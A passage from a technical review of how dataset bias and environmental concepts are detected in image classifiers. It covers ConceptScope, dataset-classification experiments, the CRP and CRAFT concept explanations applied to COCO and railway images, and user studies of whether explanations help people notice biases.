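where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild z from f(z). Training minimises

‖z − W_decᵀ f(z)‖² + λ‖f(z)‖₁

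The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activation, so only a few of the 32,768 dictionary entries are active for any one patch. Nobody specifies what the entries should represent, but many of them respond to one recognisable thing, such as railway tracks or knitted fabric.

Choi and Lim discarded entries that never activated strongly or that activated on too many images, which left 3,103, about a tenth of the total. GPT-4o then named each remaining entry from the five images that activated it most. The names are only for human readers and are not used in the later steps.

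The method can also locate a concept in the photograph, because each patch has its own activations. The patches where an entry is active form a mask of the concept, such as sand. The masks are coarse because each patch is 14 pixels wide, and they work better for lakes than for bottles.

ConceptScope then uses the masks to separate target concepts from context concepts. For each class it takes 128 random training images and the 20 most active concepts. It measures how well CLIP matches each image to the name of the class in three versions of the image: intact, with the concept covered, and with everything except the concept covered. The first comparison gives the concept's necessity and the second its sufficiency:

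N = average of P(y | whole image) / P(y | image without c)

S = average of P(y | only c) / P(y | whole image)

P is the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the class name. Choi and Lim call it the model's confidence, but it need not behave like a probability. N is above 1 if covering the concept weakens the match, and S is close to 1 if the concept alone matches nearly as well as the whole image. The alignment score is their average, A = (N + S)/2.

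A concept counts as a target concept if its alignment score is at least the class mean plus α standard deviations. The rest are context concepts. To choose α, Choi and Lim looked for the value that separated high scores from low ones most cleanly. This was 0 when averaged over six datasets, although 1 was slightly better for ImageNet.

Under the second threshold, a context concept counts as a bias concept if its strength is at least one standard deviation above the mean strength of the class's context concepts. A concept's strength is its activation averaged over all patches in all images of the class.

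### One class worked through

This example uses invented figures. The turtle class has six concepts, and every photograph gives the same similarities, so no averaging is needed. CLIP's similarity for the whole image is 0.25.

| Concept | Similarity with it covered | Similarity with it alone | N | S | A | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 0.20 | 0.26 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 1.15 | 0.20 |
| Head | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1.09 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
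| Sand | 0.25 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Surf | 0.25 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Bystander | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Rope | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

The mean alignment score is 0.91. With α = 0, the shell and the head are target concepts and the other four are context. The strengths of those four have a mean of 0.115 and a standard deviation of 0.11, so the threshold for bias is about 0.22, which only sand exceeds.

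With α = 1, the threshold for target concepts rises to 1.03 and the head becomes a context concept. It stays off the list of biases only because its strength is low. A head that filled more of the frame could have been flagged as a bias, so users of the method should check the flagged concepts before acting on them.

The invented scores are close to real ones. Choi and Lim report an average alignment score of 1.01 for target concepts and 0.87 for context concepts. In their example from the class "freight car", covering the train lowered the similarity from 0.25 to 0.20, and showing only the train raised it to 0.27. Covering the tracks or the graffiti barely changed it.

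### Two weaknesses in the sorting

CLIP's similarities determine which concepts count as part of the object, and CLIP learned from web photographs that may have the same biases as the collection under study. Suppose CLIP had learned to associate sand with turtles, so that its similarity fell to 0.23 when the sand was covered and was also 0.23 for the sand alone. Sand would then have the same alignment score as the turtle's head. With α = 0, it would count as a target concept and could never appear among the biases. Errors of this kind would hide associations so widespread that CLIP has learned them too.

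Choi and Lim checked for this by cutting 100 albatrosses out of photographs and pasting each onto an ocean background and a forest background. CLIP gave the ocean images a higher average similarity to the word "albatross" (0.281) than the forest images (0.252). The alignment scores still separated bird from background. On ocean backgrounds, "seabird" scored 1.05 and "ocean" 0.83, and on forest backgrounds, "seabird" scored 1.15 and "forest" 0.84. Each score is a ratio that compares an image with an altered copy of itself, so a background effect that raises both similarities largely cancels out.

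That is reassuring for a mild bias in one class, but it doesn't show what happens with a strong one. The researchers also repeated the sorting with three versions of CLIP trained on different collections. Their results agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.875 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But all three versions were trained on large sets of captioned images, so the agreement could come from a shared bias.

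The second weakness is that the threshold for bias is relative to the other context concepts of the same class. Suppose photographers add more pictures with surf, and its strength in the worked example rises from 0.09 to 0.35 while everything else stays the same. The threshold rises from 0.22 to 0.33, so sand, still at 0.30, is no longer a bias concept. With more context concepts in the calculation, the threshold would still shift, but by less.

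The threshold also does not compare the concept with other classes, which the table of sky, sand and tape measures showed to be necessary. The early filter removes entries that are active nearly everywhere, so it might remove a concept as common as sky. A concept common to a tenth of the classes would probably pass the filter, and ConceptScope could flag it in each of them. An investigator could fix this by dividing a concept's strength in one class by its strength in the others.

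Strength also differs from p(c|y) because it combines how many photographs contain the concept with how much of each photograph it fills. Sand that covers 80% of the frame in a fifth of the photographs can have the same strength as sand that covers 20% of the frame in four fifths of them. Choi and Lim also give, for some examples, the share of images in which the activation exceeds 0.5, which is closer to a count.

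### How well it finds known biases

Choi and Lim tested ConceptScope on datasets with known biases, including Waterbirds, CelebA and NICO++. CelebA contains celebrity faces, and about 93% of the blond people in its training set are women. The version of NICO++ they used has six classes, each with its own usual background, such as rocks for mammals and grass for birds. Its training set comes in three versions, in which 75%, 90% or 95% of the images have the usual background for their class. In the test set, every class appears equally often with every background.

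The method picks the ten test images of a class that seem to show a given background most strongly, and Precision@10 is the share of those ten that actually show it. In NICO++, ten images picked at random from a class would score about 17%, since each of the six backgrounds appears in a sixth of the class's images.

| Dataset | ConceptScope | ViG-Bias | FACTS | DOMINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
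| CelebA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| NICO++, 75% with the usual background | 72.9% | 60% | 55% | 24% |
| NICO++, 90% with the usual background | 73.1% | 66.7% | 60.8% | 24% |
| NICO++, 95% with the usual background | 74% | 65% | 61% | 24% |

The other three methods all train a classifier and look for patterns in its mistakes. DOMINO groups test images by the type of error. FACTS first trains the classifier to exaggerate its reliance on the biased feature, which makes the groups easier to separate. ViG-Bias adds heat maps of the image regions that influenced the classifier. ConceptScope has an advantage on this score, which depends on recognising the background in a photograph, because it can do so without using a classifier's mistakes. That would also explain why its score barely changes as the bias gets stronger.

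Each class in these benchmarks has one planted bias, and Precision@10 measures whether a method can find images that show it. It doesn't penalise a method for also flagging harmless concepts. This matters for the results on ordinary collections, where no one has a list of the true biases. ConceptScope found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class across ImageNet, the scene collection SUN397 and the food collection Food101. That figure depends partly on the threshold, and a cut-off of two standard deviations would have lowered it.

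Many of the individual findings are plausible, and a person can check them by looking at the images. ImageNet's mannequins often wear necklaces, its reptiles often sit in terrariums, and burgers in Food101 come with french fries. Choi and Lim also tried the method on the multi-label images of MS-COCO, where it linked cats to indoor scenes, dogs to couches, and birds to feeders and trees.

### Dividing the test set by concept

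Choi and Lim then used the counts to study where classifiers fail. They divided the test images of each ImageNet class into four groups by whether the target concept and the bias concept were each strong or weak. A concept is strong in an image if its activation is above the average for that class's training images. They measured the accuracy of 34 pretrained networks on each group, using the ImageNet validation photographs and ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings.

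The networks did best on images in which both concepts were strong, followed by images with a strong target and a weak bias concept, then images with a weak target and a strong bias concept. They did worst when both were weak. This order held across networks and for both photographs and drawings. Networks that did better on the easiest group also tended to do better on the hardest, consistent with the linear relationship that Miller and colleagues found.

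Among images with a strong target concept, accuracy was lower when the bias concept was weak, as expected if the networks rely partly on the sand in the scene. Accuracy was also higher with a strong target and a weak bias concept than with a weak target and a strong bias concept, which suggests that the networks use the object more than the scene.

But the researchers sorted existing images rather than changing them, so the groups may differ in other ways. For example, a turtle photographed away from the beach may be under water, where the light is poor. The division into strong and weak is also crude, because two images in the same group can show very different amounts of shell. So the result is a reason to suspect that the classifier relies on the scene, and to test this by changing the scene while leaving the object alone.

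### Comparing whole datasets

Another test looks for bias without counting individual concepts. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) played a game they called "Name That Dataset", training a classifier to identify which of twelve well-known datasets, including ImageNet, an image came from. If all twelve were fair samples of the visual world, the classifier could only guess and would be right about 8% of the time. It did much better, and even with only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, it was right 61% of the time, three times the rate expected by chance.

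Researchers then spent a decade building larger and more varied collections. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game with three of them: YFCC, whose images come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, whose images come from the wider web. They trained a network on a million images from each collection. It identified the source of new images 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty researchers who tried the same task averaged 45.4%, although they could browse the training images for as long as they liked.

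As a control, Liu and He drew three random samples from YFCC alone and gave each its own label. A network could memorise the labels if there were few enough images, but it did no better than chance on new images. The real collections must therefore differ in some systematic way. It is harder to tell whether they differ in what the photographs show.

Liu and He thought they did, at least in part. They tried to remove technical traces, such as those left by file compression, by blurring the images, adding noise or shrinking them. Accuracy was still 78.4% with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The features the network had learned also helped somewhat in recognising ordinary objects. But a network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4%, far above the human average, which would be surprising if the task required understanding scenes.

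### The resolution objection

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring*, argue that much of the accuracy comes from the size of the original files. DataComp images are often around 100 pixels across, while many in CC are around 640. Networks need images of a fixed size, so researchers resize them all, usually to 224 by 224 pixels. Enlarging a small image leaves it smooth, whereas shrinking a large one leaves sharp detail, and a network can learn to tell the two apart.

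To test this, they gave 1,000 computer-generated textures with no recognisable content to networks trained to identify which collection an image came from. When the textures started out at 100 by 100 pixels, the three networks assigned between 75% and 83% of them to DataComp. When they started out at 640 by 640 pixels, the networks assigned between 49% and 57% to CC. These figures would be close to 33% if size had no influence, so the effect is much clearer for small images than for large ones.

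Next, they shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to the usual size, which blurs the traces of the original resizing. The networks' accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. In another experiment, they shrank each image, enlarged it again and subtracted the result from the original, keeping only what resizing removes. Networks trained on these differences reached 88–89%, higher than on the images themselves.

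This last result is weaker evidence than it seems. The fine detail that resizing removes includes the edges of objects, so the difference images still contain outlines of what was photographed. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, found that a network could identify which collection an image came from 71.0% of the time from edge drawings alone, although edge drawings may also retain some trace of the original sharpness.

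Zeng and colleagues' other experiments are better evidence that content matters. They converted the images from the same three collections into forms that keep the content but lose most of the fine detail, and trained a new classifier on each form. Their network scored 82.0% with the original images.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Map that labels each region as wall, sky, building and so on | 69.8% |
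| Long written description | 66.1% |
| One-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| Boxes with the names of the objects in them | 61.9% |
| List of which objects are present | about 52% |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |

A caption contains no pixels, so the text classifier cannot detect traces of resizing directly. Resizing could still affect the captions, since a captioning model may describe a small, blurred image in less detail, but resolution alone seems unlikely to explain the 66.1% accuracy. Classification from the list of objects, which is the nearest thing here to a count of concepts, also beats chance by a wide margin. Zeng and colleagues found that outdoor objects such as traffic lights and clock towers indicated YFCC, while household goods and graphics indicated the other two datasets.

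Saleknia and Sabokrou propose a measure that should respond only to content. They describe each image with DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled photographs, and sort the descriptions into three clusters without using the collection names. If the collections differed greatly in content, the clusters should roughly match them. The match was 46.95%, compared with 33.3% by chance. The same procedure recovered the ten classes of a standard set of object photographs with 81.8% accuracy, so it can find groups when they are distinct.

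Clustering is likely to understate the difference, however, because it follows the largest contrasts between images. If two collections each contained equal numbers of dogs and cars, with the dogs on grass in one and on sofas in the other, two clusters would probably separate dogs from cars. The clusters would then match the collections 50% of the time, the same as chance, even though the background of every dog photograph shows which collection it came from. An environmental concept would reveal this kind of bias. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried up to ten clusters and the agreement remained low, but ten is few for collections that cover almost anything people photograph. The average colour of an image, used with labels, identifies its collection slightly better than their clusters do.

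The collections therefore seem to differ in both resolution and content. The 84.7% reflects both differences, so it is probably a poor measure of how much their scenes differ. It also can't be split neatly between resolution and content, because many images would be recognisable from either one.

Even a perfect version of the game would provide little information about any one class, because it compares collections with each other and so misses biases they share. If two collections both show turtles on beaches, a player may be unable to tell which collection a turtle photograph came from. ImageNet's training and validation photographs probably share biases in this way, since nearly the same procedure produced both.

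### From the data to a classifier

A count of scene concepts describes the training data, so it is the same for every classifier trained on that data, even though those classifiers can differ greatly. For instance, the networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds differed widely in worst-group accuracy, but counting the backgrounds in the dataset could not have revealed those differences.

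A developer's other choices also affect how well the count predicts what a network learns. Many networks train on one collection of images before another, and they may retain associations from the first that a count of the second would miss. Developers also often crop training photographs at random, which can remove the sand from some turtle photographs and the turtle from others, so the proportions of concepts used in training differ slightly from those an investigator counted.

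A count is more useful for ruling a concept out than for showing that a network uses it. If sand is equally common in every class, it gives a network trained only on those photographs little help in telling the classes apart. If sand is fifteen times as common with turtles, finding out whether the network uses it requires examining the network as well as the data. A method called BAGEL directly compares the concepts in the network with those in the data.

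## What concept explanations found in multi-label classifiers

A concept-based explanation is derived from a trained network rather than from its training images, so two networks trained on the same images can have different explanations. In multi-label classifiers, Amjad and colleagues found people in the explanations of "tennis racket" and railway platforms in the explanations of "person", and they interpret these as signs of dataset bias. Whether that interpretation is right depends on what their two explanation methods measure.

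### The networks and the labels

Amjad and colleagues used the 118,000 training images in the 2017 release of MS-COCO. The labels of the official test images are not public, so they set aside a tenth of the training images for testing. They trained two convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, ResNet50 and VGG-16, for 350 passes through the remaining 106,200 images. They saved copies of each network during training, known as checkpoints, and chose one that performed well and one that performed poorly.

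| Network and checkpoint | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, good | 82.85% | 58.84 | 85.50 | 60.84 |
| VGG-16, good | 84.26% | 59.74 | 86.91 | 58.84 |
| ResNet50, poor | 58.24% | 53.82 | 77.04 | 42.92 |
| VGG-16, poor | 52.85% | 53.62 | 74.50 | 46.12 |

Even the good ResNet50 is wrong in about four out of ten "yes" answers, which its accuracy doesn't show. The good VGG-16's F1 score is lower than both its precision and its recall, which is impossible for a single label. The F1 scores are therefore presumably averages over labels, and some labels must have had much lower scores than others.

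The study was meant to cover the 20 most frequently annotated labels. But its results also include "apple", "fork", "parking meter" and "tennis racket", which are not in the published list of 20, so it is unclear exactly which labels the networks could output.

People often appear with many of the listed objects, but not all of them. They are in 93% of the images with a kite, 91% with a handbag and 87% with an umbrella, but in only about 25% with a bird and 24% with a sheep. A person in an image therefore makes a kite more likely and a bird less likely.

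### Concept Relevance Propagation

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, introduced the first of the two methods, usually shortened to CRP. It extends an older technique that divides the network's score for one label among the parts of the picture. The network first processes the photograph as usual. The technique then takes the score for "car", for example, and passes it backwards one layer at a time. Each unit receives a share in proportion to what it contributed:

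R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, zᵢⱼ is the amount unit i in the layer below contributed to unit j's input, and zⱼ is the sum of those contributions. If unit j has a relevance of 6 and two units contributed 2 and 1 to its input, they receive relevances of 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. The relevance assigned to the pixels forms a heat map of the areas that supported the label.

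A heat map shows where the evidence for a prediction is, but not which feature there matters. A bright patch on a bird's head could reflect the colour of the eye, its shape or both. CRP separates these possibilities by using the channels of a convolutional layer, each of which responds to a particular pattern anywhere in the picture. It ranks the channels by their relevance to the prediction. To produce a heat map for one channel, it sets the relevance of the others to zero and traces the remaining relevance back to the pixels.

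An investigator works out what a channel responds to by looking at its reference images. These are the photographs in a collection for which the channel had the highest relevance, with only the relevant areas showing. The investigator then names the channel, for example "road" or "red spot".

Achtibat and colleagues select reference images by relevance because a channel can respond strongly to a picture without supporting the label. In one network, two channels for round buttons responded to both remote controls and laptop keyboards. In the CRP analysis, they supported the label "remote control" but counted against "laptop".

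A channel can have high relevance even when the network's answer does not depend on it. Achtibat and colleagues examined a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it. Several channels that respond to white lettering had high relevance for "safe", so they switched off the 20 most relevant channels in the watermarked area one after another and recorded the network's confidence. They concluded that the channels helped but were not decisive, because the network could also recognise the safe from other features.

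One of these lettering channels also helped the network recognise pumas by their whiskers and spider webs by their threads, so the same channel can represent an environmental concept for one class and a target concept for another.

### CRAFT

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) introduced the second method, which looks for concepts across many photographs at once. The method first collects images that the network gives a certain label, whether or not the label is right, so that the explanation also covers the network's mistakes. It then cuts these images into crops, resizes the crops and runs them through part of the network to produce a table A, with one row of activations for each crop.

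The next step is non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates A by the product of two smaller tables, U and W, that contain no negative numbers. It minimises

½‖A − UWᵀ‖²

W contains a small set of concept vectors, and U gives the amount of each concept in each crop. For example, a crop of a saw lying in grass might be 0.8 times a "blade" vector plus 0.3 times a "vegetation" vector. Because the method can add concepts but not subtract them, the results are usually easier to interpret.

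As with CRP, people name the concepts, here by looking at the crops that contain the most of each one. For ImageNet's "chain saw" class, the concepts in a ResNet50 appeared to be two parts of the saw (the engine and the blade) and four things that are not part of it (a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk).

CRAFT then estimates how much each concept matters. It multiplies the concept amounts in U by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and passes them through the rest of the network. A concept's importance is its total Sobol index,

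Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except i)] / Var(Y)

where Y is the network's output. This is the share of the variation in the output that remains, on average, when only the multiplier for concept i is free to vary. If the score were simply 3 times the blade multiplier plus the jeans multiplier, the blade's index would be 0.9 and the jeans' 0.1, because variance grows with the square of the weight.

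Some concepts are hard to interpret because the later layers of a network merge several features into one. For these, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and repeats the factorisation in an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues asked 73 volunteers whether a crop fitted better with the original concept or with one of its sub-concepts. The volunteers chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time.

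Factorisation finds vectors that reproduce the activations well, so it tends to find whatever is common in the crops. The Sobol index separately measures how much each concept affects the prediction. Since most backpack photographs contain a person, factorisation would probably find a person concept for "backpack" even if people had no effect on that prediction. The concept's Sobol index would then be close to zero.

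Fel and colleagues give an example in which the important concepts help explain a mistake. A ResNet50 labelled an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel", and the two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which are both common in photographs of people with shovels. Fel and colleagues also warn that people may see what they expect in a group of crops, and that the factorisation may have more than one solution, although their results varied little between runs.

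### Distinctiveness, concept error and mutual information

Amjad and colleagues compared the explanations using measures from earlier research. Concept distinctiveness measures how far apart two concept vectors point:

D = 1 − (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| |v₂|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. If a layer had only two activations, with (3, 4) as the vector for "person" and (4, 3) for "track", the dot product would be 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has length 5, so the cosine would be 24/25 = 0.96 and the distinctiveness would be 1 − 0.96 = 0.04, meaning that the network represents the two concepts almost identically. Vectors at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a distinctiveness of 1.

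Distinctiveness stays between 0 and 1 only if the vectors have no negative entries, as with CRAFT's vectors and activations after a ReLU. Otherwise, it can reach 2. The measure is defined for a pair of concepts, but Amjad and colleagues often report one figure for a whole label without explaining how they combined the pairs.

Low distinctiveness suggests that the network does not separate two concepts well. A network can still be biased when distinctiveness is high, because it can represent the turtle's shell and the sand quite separately and use both to recognise turtles.

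Concept error is meant to measure the use of wrong or irrelevant concepts. Amjad and colleagues had no list of correct concepts for each label, so they made a rough one by keeping the concepts that belonged to the labelled object and excluding the environmental ones. If a method returned ten concepts for "car" and three were road, driver and traffic light, the concept error would be about 0.3, assuming all concepts count equally.

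Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two labels A and B it is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where the sum covers the four combinations of present and absent. As an invented example, take 1,000 images, of which 550 show a person, 50 a backpack and 46 both. The mutual information is about 0.017 with natural logarithms. It would be zero if backpacks were equally common with and without people. It is low here partly because backpacks are rare, since even knowing for certain which images contain one is worth only about 0.2 on this scale.

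Amjad and colleagues calculated mutual information between labels and also between concepts, but they don't describe how they adapted it to concept vectors.

### Results on COCO

The paper's clearest example of an environmental concept comes from the class "tennis racket", whose concepts in the good VGG-16 are full of people. For "car", CRP produced environmental concepts in both the good and the poor ResNet50. Amjad and colleagues also observed that explanations for labels from the same broad category, such as "baseball glove" and "tennis racket", often included environmental concepts from related classes.

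They give the most detailed figures for "person", using CRAFT. The confusion score measures how much the network mixes up a label with others.

| Network and checkpoint | Concept error | Distinctiveness | Confusion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, good | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| VGG-16, good | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| VGG-16, poor | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| ResNet50, poor | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

In both networks, the good checkpoint has lower concept error, higher distinctiveness and less confusion. Amjad and colleagues conclude that distinct concepts reduce confusion. However, the table has only four rows and covers one label. The good checkpoints were also better in every other respect, so better training could have improved all three measures without one causing another.

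Some of the confusion at the poor checkpoints may have little to do with the scene. Amjad and colleagues list the labels that the poor ResNet50 confused most with "person", "car", "motorcycle", "truck" and "boat", and "backpack" comes first for all except "boat". Backpacks often appear with people, but a network that simply overpredicted "backpack" would produce much the same list.

At the good checkpoints, the concepts that share information often correspond to objects that appear together. In VGG-16, the concepts for "traffic light" shared the most information with those for "person" and "car". About 60% of the images with a traffic light contain a person, and a similar share contain a car. This is consistent with the network having learned the association from the dataset. A comparison with "bird" or "sheep", which appear with people much less often, would help test this. If people turned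 up just as often in the explanations for those labels, co-occurrence would not explain the result well.

### The railway images

Amjad and colleagues also trained a ResNet50 on the colour images in OSDaR23, a multi-sensor dataset for self-driving trains. It reached 95.92% accuracy and an F1 score of 79.93. In the training images, people consistently appear near platforms or staircases, and the CRP explanations for "person" relied heavily on these surroundings, which the dataset does not label.

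The paper reports that "person" had its lowest distinctiveness with "track" and a high concept error, but gives no figures for either. It concludes that the network would generalise poorly and that the misattribution is dangerous.

The danger is plausible because a train's detector has to recognise people on open line as well as at stations. If the network relies heavily on the platform to recognise a person, it may miss people who are far from one. But the study did not test the network on such images. Low distinctiveness between "person" and "track" does not establish that the network would miss these people either. The two concepts might overlap simply because people and tracks appear together in the images used to find the concepts.

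### Does the answer depend on the concept?

The explanations are good evidence that the networks represent people, platforms and other surroundings, but the evidence that the networks' predictions depend on these surroundings is weaker.

Amjad and colleagues decided by eye which concepts were environmental. They acknowledge that their list of correct concepts is subjective and recommend a structured study with human judges. The list also makes part of the argument circular, because concept error counts environmental concepts as errors by definition. A high concept error therefore cannot be independent evidence that using these concepts is a mistake.

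The published concept errors are also hard to reconcile. For "person" in the good ResNet50, one table gives 0.20 and another gives 0.7291. The second table's figures for the poor checkpoint are also much higher.

| Label in ResNet50, second table | Concept error, good checkpoint | Concept error, poor checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.7291 | 0.8136 |
| Car | 0.5385 | 0.6388 |
| Dining table | 0.0166 | 0.0753 |

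The first table covers only CRAFT, and the second may use CRP or a different calculation, but the paper does not explain the difference. Both tables show higher error at the poor checkpoint, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size. An error of 0.20 would mean that the explanation of "person" consists mostly of parts of people, and an error of 0.73 would mean that it consists mostly of other things.

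The concept error for "dining table" is also puzzling. It is below 0.02, even though the class's concepts share the most information with those for "chair" and "cup", which seems like an environmental association. Perhaps the researchers counted chairs and cups as part of a dining table. The mutual information scores may also contain a mistake. The two highest scores for "person" are 0.0221 and 0.0176 at both ResNet50 checkpoints, but they belong to "handbag" and "backpack" at one and to "tie" and "umbrella" at the other.

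Amjad and colleagues did not test whether removing anything from the photographs changed the classifier's predictions, which is the most important gap in their study. CRAFT calculates importance scores by varying concepts inside the network, so the scores are relevant to whether the classifier relies on a concept, but the paper doesn't report them for the environmental concepts it identifies. A high score for the people in "tennis racket" would have been much stronger evidence of reliance than their presence in the explanation.

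*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses a more direct test on small pictures of clothing with artificial shortcuts. It tests each network on pictures that contain only the object, on a uniform background, and on pictures that contain only the shortcut. When the shortcut is the background, the test also fills in the area where the object was, so that the object's outline does not reveal the answer. For "tennis racket", the equivalent would be pictures of a racket without a player and of a player without a racket. Amjad and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues (2020), who compared how well a network recognised objects with and without their usual context.

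*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studied methods that explain a network using a probe dataset, a separate collection of images with labelled concepts. It found that different probe datasets led to very different explanations of the same network. The concepts were also often harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain, which makes it doubtful that the network used them to recognise those classes.

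CRP and CRAFT don't need labelled concepts, so these results do not apply to them directly. But both still depend on a chosen set of images, CRP for its reference images and CRAFT for its crops. If every available photograph of a person was taken on a station platform, the reference images for a channel that responds to people will also show platforms, even if the channel responds only to the person. The separate heat maps help because they can show whether the relevance lies on the person or on the platform.

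### Attention to the background

Even when a heat map highlights the background, the network may not be faulty. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, tested this with computer-generated images of 82 types of German traffic sign. They made six datasets that differed only in the camera angles and in whether the background matched the sign. In the correlated datasets, each sign appeared in its most likely setting, so a wildlife warning, for example, appeared in the countryside. In the others, they chose urban and natural backgrounds at random.

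Researchers trained three types of network on each dataset and used Kernel SHAP to estimate how much each area of the picture contributed to the network's answer. They then calculated the share of the positive contributions that fell on the sign. For the ConvNeXt-Small network with signs seen from the front, this share was 65.9% after training with random backgrounds and 63.3% after training with correlated ones. The correlated backgrounds lowered the share in eight of nine comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.6 percentage points. Grad-CAM, a second heat-map method, showed differences of up to 13 points but more exceptions to this pattern.

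Changing the task had a larger effect. When Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on signs of a single shape, such as triangles, the share on the sign rose by 2.7 to 8 points compared with networks trained on all the shapes. They suggest that networks trained to tell circles from triangles look at the surrounding area to find the edge of the sign. The single-shape networks also had to distinguish only 25 classes instead of 82, so shape may not be the whole explanation.

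The extra attention to correlated backgrounds barely affected accuracy. ConvNeXt-Small, trained on front views with correlated backgrounds, scored 99.89% on new images of the same kind and 99.80% on images with random backgrounds. Trained on random backgrounds instead, it scored 99.88% and 99.83%. But the signs were very easy to recognise, and knowing that a scene is urban or rural only slightly narrows down the 82 classes. A background that nearly determined the class could have reduced accuracy much more.

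Relevance around a person is therefore ambiguous in the railway network. It might arise because the network uses the platform as a clue, or because the person's outline contrasts with the background. Moving the person to a different background would help distinguish these cases.

### Can people find a bias from explanations?

People can learn about the data from an environmental concept only if they notice it. Two experiments suggest that concept explanations can help them notice it when the bias is visible and fairly simple.

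Achtibat and colleagues trained one network to use a thick black border around the picture and another not to use it. They showed participants pictures with the border, along with explanations from one of five methods, and asked whether the border had affected the prediction. Each method had 25 participants.

| Explanation | Correctly said the border mattered | Correctly said it did not |
|---|---|---|
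| CRP | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would score 50% in both columns. CRP did best, but its users still reported an effect in 27.4% of the cases without one. If only one network in ten used the border, about 27% of CRP users' positive answers would be correct. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since the people who used Integrated Gradients, another heat-map method, did worst and were the most confident.

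In the experiment by Fel and colleagues, participants studied a biased classifier of huskies and wolves and then predicted its answers on new pictures. In the last of three sessions, those who saw CRAFT explanations were right 95.5% of the time, compared with 84.1% for those who saw Grad-CAM and 62.9% for those who saw no explanations. But when the task was to understand why a classifier confused red foxes with kit foxes, CRAFT users scored 49.4%, lower than the 58.8% scored by people without explanations.

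Participants in the border experiment knew which feature to look for, but an investigator checking a new dataset usually doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks known to rely on an artificial cue. They then tested whether heat maps, concept-based methods and methods that find influential training images would reveal the cue to someone who did not know about it. All three were ineffective when the cue was unknown, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The heat maps could also suggest that a network relied on a spurious cue when it did not.

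Other researchers are more optimistic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare types of explanation on the same problem and argues that some may be able to detect unknown cues. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) criticises the usual practice of inspecting heat maps one at a time, because it assumes that a person can see the shortcut, and presents an automated check across many images. The failures that Adebayo and colleagues found are probably less serious for environmental concepts such as a platform or a tennis player, which are much easier to see than a slight blur.

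In studies with people, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that explanations became much less useful when they contained more than 32 concepts. Existing methods often use hundreds.

People may not see a concept as a problem even when it is visible. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) asked 59 people to rate a simulated AI system that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. After each decision, participants saw five other pictures that supposedly activated the system in a similar way. The researchers varied whether these pictures matched the original in background and in the person's distance from the tracks, direction and action. If all five had the same background, this implied that the system was using it, although it was irrelevant to the danger.

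| Feature | Average rating when it stayed the same | Average rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants rated the system higher when it kept the relevant features the same. Repeating the background made no statistically significant difference to the ratings, and 40 of the 59 participants rated the two versions within five points of each other. Of the rest, 14 preferred repeated backgrounds and five preferred varied ones. When the person's distance from the tracks varied, participants on average rated repeated backgrounds higher, so they favoured the system for using the scenery when it seemed to ignore the most important feature.

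An instruction video had warned participants that overly similar pictures might make the system less reliable in new situations. Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have judged how important each feature was to the danger, not whether the system should use it. If so, they would have ignored the background because it seemed unimportant.

The participants were not experts in railways or AI, so specialists looking for dataset bias might do better. But the system and its explanations were simulated, and the repeated backgrounds were easy to spot. A real system might produce pictures that share only sunny weather or a rural setting, which even a careful investigator could miss.

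## Testing a trained classifier for scene concepts

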